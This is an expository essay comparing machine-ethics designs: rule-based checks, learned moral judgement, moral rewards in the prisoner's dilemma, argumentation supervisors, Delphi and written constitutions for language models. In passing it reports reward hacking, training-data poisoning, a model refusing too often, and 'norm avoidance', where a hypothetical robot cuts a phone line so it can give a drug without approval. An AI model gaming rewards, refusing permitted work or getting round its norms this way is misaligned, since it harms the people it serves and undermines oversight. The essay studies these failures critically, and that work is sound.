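Regulators can read a rule and check whether a machine obeys it. But someone has to define words such as "harm" for every situation, and rules can conflict. In one of Isaac Asimov's stories, a robot gets stuck and leaves its human colleagues in danger, because moving either way would make it more likely to break one of its laws. Ranking rules by importance can prevent some deadlocks, but people disagree about which rules matter most.

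A machine can learn preferences that nobody knows how to state, and if it keeps learning, it can adapt as those preferences change. But it may also find ways to earn reward that its designers never intended (*reward hacking*), and an attacker can plant misleading examples in its training data. Tennant and colleagues also mention the worry that late training may only put an easily removed "safety wrapper" round an otherwise unchanged model.

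They favour hybrids in which people state the principle and the machine learns how to act on it. They found few examples of such hybrids and describe their four case studies as proof of concept.

In another design, described in *A pluralist hybrid model for moral AIs*, explicit rules make the decision and a learning system estimates the quantities that the rules need. On the ward, the learning system might estimate the risk that another dose would stop the patient's breathing, and a rule would forbid the dose if that risk exceeded a set limit. Kim, Hooker and Donaldson, in *Taking Principles Seriously*, similarly write moral principles in formal logic and use observation to supply facts, to avoid deriving what people ought to do from what they do or approve of. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) argues on similar grounds that an earlier hybrid might be a practical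 way to teach a machine but was not genuine ethical reasoning. The objection is a fair warning about learned values, but writing a principle in logic doesn't justify it either, as the added premise in Gewirth's proof showed.

### Moral rewards

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, trained language models to play the *iterated prisoner's dilemma*. In this game, two players repeatedly choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each player gets more points in a round by defecting, whatever the other does, but both get more if both cooperate than if both defect. Developers would normally reward an agent with its own points. Tennant and colleagues used moral rewards instead:

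utilitarian reward = own points + opponent's points

deontological reward = −ξ if the agent defects when its opponent cooperated in the previous round, and 0 otherwise

The manifesto also gives an equality reward:

equality reward = 1 − |own points − opponent's points| / (own points + opponent's points)

The table shows the results of these formulas for the manifesto's version of the game. The last column is for the case where the opponent cooperated in the previous round and ξ is 3.

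| Agent's move / opponent's move | Agent's points | Utilitarian | Equality | Deontological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate / cooperate | 3 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Cooperate / defect | 1 | 5 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Defect / cooperate | 4 | 5 | 0.4 | −3 |
| Defect / defect | 2 | 4 | 1 | −3 |

A utilitarian agent gains 1 by cooperating, whatever its opponent does. An equality agent gets the same reward for mutual defection as for mutual cooperation, since both outcomes are equal for the two players. That may be why it was the least efficient learner in earlier simulations with simpler learning programs.

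The formula is the formal part of this design, and the model learns which moves earn the reward. People choose the principle and the size of the penalty, and they judge that the game adequately represents real conflicts between self-interest and the common good.

Tennant and colleagues trained agents against another language model and against *tit-for-tat*, a fixed strategy that copies the other player's last move. They found that moral rewards could teach an agent to cooperate and could make it unlearn a selfish strategy it had learned first. They also tested the agents on four other games with the same form but different payoffs. Some of the moral strategies carried over, but the utilitarian agent did not follow its principle in all four games.

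A possible reason, based on the table, is that "always cooperate" earns exactly as much utilitarian reward in the prisoner's dilemma as "do whatever maximises the total", so training can't distinguish them. In a game that pays each player 4 if both defect and 1 if both cooperate (invented numbers), an agent that had learned only to cooperate would get the utilitarian answer wrong. The trained models also became more likely to answer unrelated questions with the words for their game moves when the format was similar, so they had learned something about the format as well as about cooperation.

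An agent that always cooperates is also easy to exploit. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) cites studies in which ethical constraints encouraged language models to cooperate but made them more vulnerable to self-interested opponents. Against an opponent that always defects, the utilitarian agent should accept 1 point a round while its opponent gets 4, because their combined 5 points exceed the 4 they would get if both defected. The deontological reward leaves an agent free to defect in return.

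Developers can also train a model on examples of good choices. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) does this with GPT-4o and a version of the game in which the players move in turn. The examples for its moral agent come from a formula that economists call *homo moralis*. It gives a weight κ to the points the agent would get if both players made the same move:

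utility = (1 − κ) × own points + κ × own points if both made this move

With the points in the table, cooperating against a defector is worth (1 − κ) × 1 + κ × 3 = 1 + 2κ, and defecting is worth 2. Cooperating is therefore better if κ is above 0.5, and the same threshold applies against a cooperator. The formula resembles the question "what if everybody did that?", which Levine and colleagues found underlies some human judgements.

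A fixed formula is easy to inspect but can't adjust to users with different values. In *A Roadmap for Human-Agent Moral Alignment*, Tennant therefore proposes combining moral rewards with reward models learned from people's preferences.

### A supervisor that weighs stakeholders' arguments

*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) compares a learning agent to Pinocchio, who will do anything for a reward and needs Jiminy Cricket to tell him right from wrong. In the paper's design, π-NoCCHIO, the agent learns its task by trial and error. Advisers represent stakeholders such as the user, the manufacturer and the police, and a formal reasoning program works out which of their norms apply in the agent's current situation.

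The advisers use *formal argumentation*, which represents reasons as points in a diagram and draws an arrow from each reason to any reason it defeats. One reason can defeat a norm, and another can reinstate the norm by defeating that reason. An invented case on the ward has four arguments:

1. The hospital's adviser argues that the dose is due, so the robot should give it.
2. The patient's adviser argues that the patient is breathing too slowly, which defeats argument 1.
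3. The manufacturer's adviser argues that the breathing sensor has come loose, which defeats argument 2.
4. The nurses' adviser argues that a nurse has just counted the breaths by hand, which defeats argument 3.

A standard method is to accept every argument that nothing attacks, reject whatever the accepted arguments attack, and repeat with the arguments that remain. Here it accepts argument 4 and so rejects argument 3. Nothing that remains attacks argument 2, so the method accepts it and rejects argument 1, and the robot withholds the dose. Without the nurse's count, the method would have accepted argument 3, and the robot would have given the dose.

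If two arguments attack each other and nothing else bears on them, this method accepts neither, so a person has to judge which is stronger. People also use their judgement to choose the stakeholders, reasons and arrows. Writing all this down takes a lot of work, so Alcaraz proposes an algorithm that extracts the arguments from data, but the supposedly formal part then depends on learning too.

The supervisor's control over the agent also depends on how the system uses its verdict. An earlier supervisor described in the manifesto uses deontic logic to remove forbidden actions before the agent chooses. If no action complies fully, it gives the agent a relaxed set of permissible actions. Another earlier design turns the verdict into a number and combines it with the reward for the task. For example, if the task were worth 10 and the penalty for breaking a norm were 6, the agent would do best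 by breaking the norm. Some designs therefore require the agent to put compliance ahead of its task.

Even an agent that always complies with its norms may find a way around one, which Alcaraz calls *norm avoidance*. Suppose the robot must get a pharmacist's approval before giving an opioid, unless the phone line to the pharmacy is down. It might learn to cut the line, which would create the exception and let it give the drug without breaking the norm. Alcaraz proposes a way to reduce this problem in reinforcement learning. But he tested the supervisor on a simulated taxi, where the designer can list the relevant facts far more easily than on a ward.

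### A learned judge that rules can correct

Delphi, which once approved of genocide if it made everyone happy, at first relied only on learned judgement. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) introduced the program, and Jiang, Hwang and colleagues gave a later account in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (2025). They trained a language model on the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of about 1.7 million of people's judgements of everyday situations. The model learned from these examples, so nobody had to state the principles behind them.

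Delphi's answers can depend on context. According to Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas*, Delphi rates ignoring a phone call from one's boss as bad, even on a workday, but as justifiable during a meeting. Other answers are harder to defend. Nautilus' *AI Is Already Making Moral Choices for Us. Now What?* reports that Delphi labelled becoming a robot "bad" and becoming a cyborg "acceptable". Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that Delphi's answers were favourable to spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's own children and became unfavourable only at $15 billion. Visitors to Delphi's website soon got racist and sexist answers, and the site added a disclaimer within days.

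Jiang and colleagues also built a hybrid version of Delphi, in which explicit moral principles can correct the learned verdict. Explicit principles could help with illegal acts, which Delphi has trouble judging. Its designers say that being in a hurry should never make it acceptable to run a red light, and a simple rule could enforce that. But many people would excuse a driver who runs a red light in an emergency, and the simple rule would wrongly condemn her. If the rule makes an exception for emergencies, the program needs learned judgement again to tell an emergency from a hurry.

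Giving the rule a weight, instead of making it absolute, helps only with some mistakes. Suppose the rule against running red lights has a weight of 0.8, and the program allows a driver to break it only if the learned judge's confidence that doing so is acceptable exceeds that weight. A confidence of 0.6 for the hurried driver would be too low, but 0.95 for the emergency would be enough. The method still fails when the judge is confidently wrong, so a learned judge should not be able to override a rule against genocide at any confidence level.

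### Written principles that a model interprets

In Anthropic's original *Constitutional AI* method, as Tennant and colleagues describe it, developers give a language model a principle written in ordinary language, such as an instruction to choose the more ethical answer and avoid toxicity and racism. They then use the model's choices between answers to train a reward model, which scores the answers of the model under training. Some principles came from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, some from companies' terms of service and others from researchers.

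The principles are explicit, but it is hard to see how training turns them into behaviour, so Tennant and colleagues place this method nearer to pure learning than their other case studies. They add that the original work showed an improvement only in harmlessness.

Anthropic's 2026 constitution for Claude relies more on the model's judgement. It explains the reasons for most of what Anthropic wants and generally favours good judgement over strict rules, but it absolutely prohibits a few things, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic wants Claude to treat moral questions as open and to adjust principles and intuitions in light of each other, a method close to reflective equilibrium. Intuition also serves as a check on argument, since Claude should suspect its reasoning, however convincing, if it leads to a conclusion that seriously conflicts with basic values most people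 share.

This check would catch a clever argument for giving the fatal dose, but it could also have caught a sound argument against slavery in a society that accepted slavery. Anthropic partly allows for this by letting Claude reach unconventional conclusions in discussion while expecting its conduct to stay conventional by default. That seems sensible for an agent whose judgement people can't yet verify, although the agent will sometimes go along with a wrong it has correctly identified. The constitution is also only a statement of what Anthropic hopes for. In *Blind Refusal*, Claude was better than most models at telling bad rules from good ones, but it still refused too often.

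### What to do when the parts disagree

Suppose a hospital robot has a rule to give a painkiller every four hours and a learned judgement that this patient should not have it. If the rule always prevails, the patient may die. Letting a rule prevail makes more sense when it sets a maximum dose. Such a rule is precise and has few good exceptions, and mistakenly breaking it can kill the patient. The robot can obey it by withholding the drug and calling for help. Rules that only forbid actions can't produce a deadlock, because the robot can satisfy them all by doing nothing. Asimov's robot got stuck because one law required it to carry out an order while another required it to keep itself out of danger.

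If judgement always overrides the rules, the robot withholds the dose, but people can also persuade it to break good rules. A con man might convince it that a patient needs three times the maximum dose. A reasonable compromise is to let judgement stop an action that a rule requires, but not permit one that a rule forbids. The hospital would still need to watch for patients left in pain because the robot withheld a painkiller.

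Asking a person is useful if there is time and the person has information that the robot lacks. The nurse's supervisor had not seen the patient and told her to follow the rule. If the robot makes 2,000 decisions a day and its rules and learned judgement conflict in 5% of them, it will ask 100 questions a day, and a tired doctor may start approving everything. The robot also needs a default action while it waits. In this case, it should withhold the dose and keep checking the patient's breathing.

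A disagreement can also reveal that the rule is bad. The hospital might add an exception for slow breathing, which would be reflective equilibrium applied to a rulebook. But the robot should not rewrite the rule during a case, because an agent that can change any rule it disagrees with is acting on judgement alone. Staff can review the case afterwards and test the new wording against past patients' records. An exception for every drowsy patient, for example, would have saved this one but denied relief to many others who were only sleepy after surgery.

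### Why two checks may be little better than one

As a hypothetical example, suppose a rule check misses 10% of wrongful actions, a learned judge misses 20%, and the robot acts only if neither flags the action. If the errors are independent, 0.1 × 0.2 = 2% of wrongful actions get past both checks. If the judge tends to miss the same actions as the rule check, the figure can be as high as 10%.

| Share of the rule check's misses that the judge also misses | Wrongful actions that pass both checks, out of 1,000 |
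|---|---|
| 20% (independent errors) | 20 |
| 50% | 50 |
| 100% | 100 |

In the last row, adding the judge has no benefit, although it catches 80% of wrongful actions when tested alone. Developers therefore need to test the judge on the cases that the rule check misses, as well as measuring the overall accuracy of each.

Shared training data makes overlap likely. In Constitutional AI, the model that applies the principles may have learned from much the same text as the model it corrects. Even a theorem prover adds little protection if the language model supplying its facts leaves out the patient's breathing. Human checks can overlap too, for example if the same doctors write the rules and label the training examples.

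A separate sensor that stops the pump when breathing becomes too slow would probably add more protection than a third opinion based on the same notes. The sensor can fail, but the causes, such as a loose wire, have little to do with whether the notes are missing something.

Extra checks also block more proper actions. If the rule check wrongly stops 5% of proper doses, the judge wrongly stops 10%, and these errors are independent, together they stop 14.5% of proper doses (1 − 0.95 × 0.9). A hospital that gave every check a veto would have fewer overdoses but would leave more patients in unnecessary pain.

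### When obeying the design counts as moral

In *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) ask when a reinforcement learning agent's behaviour can properly be described as moral. *Metanormative theory* studies what morality has in common with other standards, such as self-interest. A reward function sets a standard, since an action can be better or worse depending on the reward it earns. An agent's ordinary reward represents something like its self-interest, so Knoks and Slavkovik argue that the agent needs a separate moral reward function before its behaviour can be called morally right or wrong.

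Tennant's utilitarian and deontological rewards meet this condition. Knoks and Slavkovik criticise an experiment for failing it, in which Noothigattu and colleagues taught an agent to play Pac-Man without eating ghosts. The rewards behind the agent's "constrained" behaviour combined the ordinary aims of the game with penalties for eating ghosts, so there was no distinct moral standard by which to judge the agent.

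A moral standard can be bad even when it has a separate function. In a comic example by Abel and colleagues, an agent doesn't know whether it is ethical to bake people a cake or to kill them. Baking earns 1 if baking is ethical, and killing earns 3 if killing is. The agent can also ask a companion first. If the two possibilities are equally likely and a wrong choice earns nothing, baking at once has an expected reward of 0.5, killing at once 1.5, and asking first 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. The agent therefore learns to ask and then do as the companion says. If the answer is "kill", killing three people is morally right by the standard built into the agent. JoJo's father could likewise write a reward function for pleasing him and call it moral. Designers can use the test that Knoks and Slavkovik propose to find where the moral standard is, but people still have to judge whether it is a decent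 one.

Another problem is that a reward is a single number, while an action usually has several reasons for and against it. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues give their agent several reward functions in a fixed order of importance. It maximises the first, then the second as far as the first allows, and so on. Knoks and Slavkovik prefer this to a single reward because each function can represent a different kind of reason, but they object that the order never changes. Saving a drowning child matters more than keeping a promise to meet a friend for dinner, but if welfare always ranked above promises, a nurse would have to break a solemn promise to a dying patient to spare a colleague a moment's boredom.

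Even an agent that earns the maximum moral reward may do the right thing for a bad reason. Knoks and Slavkovik give the example of someone who donates to Doctors Without Borders because most doctors have brown eyes. They add that "it maximised the reward" is not much of a justification. They leave aside whether it would be fitting to blame such agents. Their account would let people call an agent's behaviour moral without treating the agent as responsible.

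Responsible agency requires some ability to respond to the reasons themselves. Researchers could also use the antidote to test whether the hybrid robot has this ability. If the robot refused to give the antidote when no rule forbade it, that would suggest it had learned only to avoid injecting drowsy patients.
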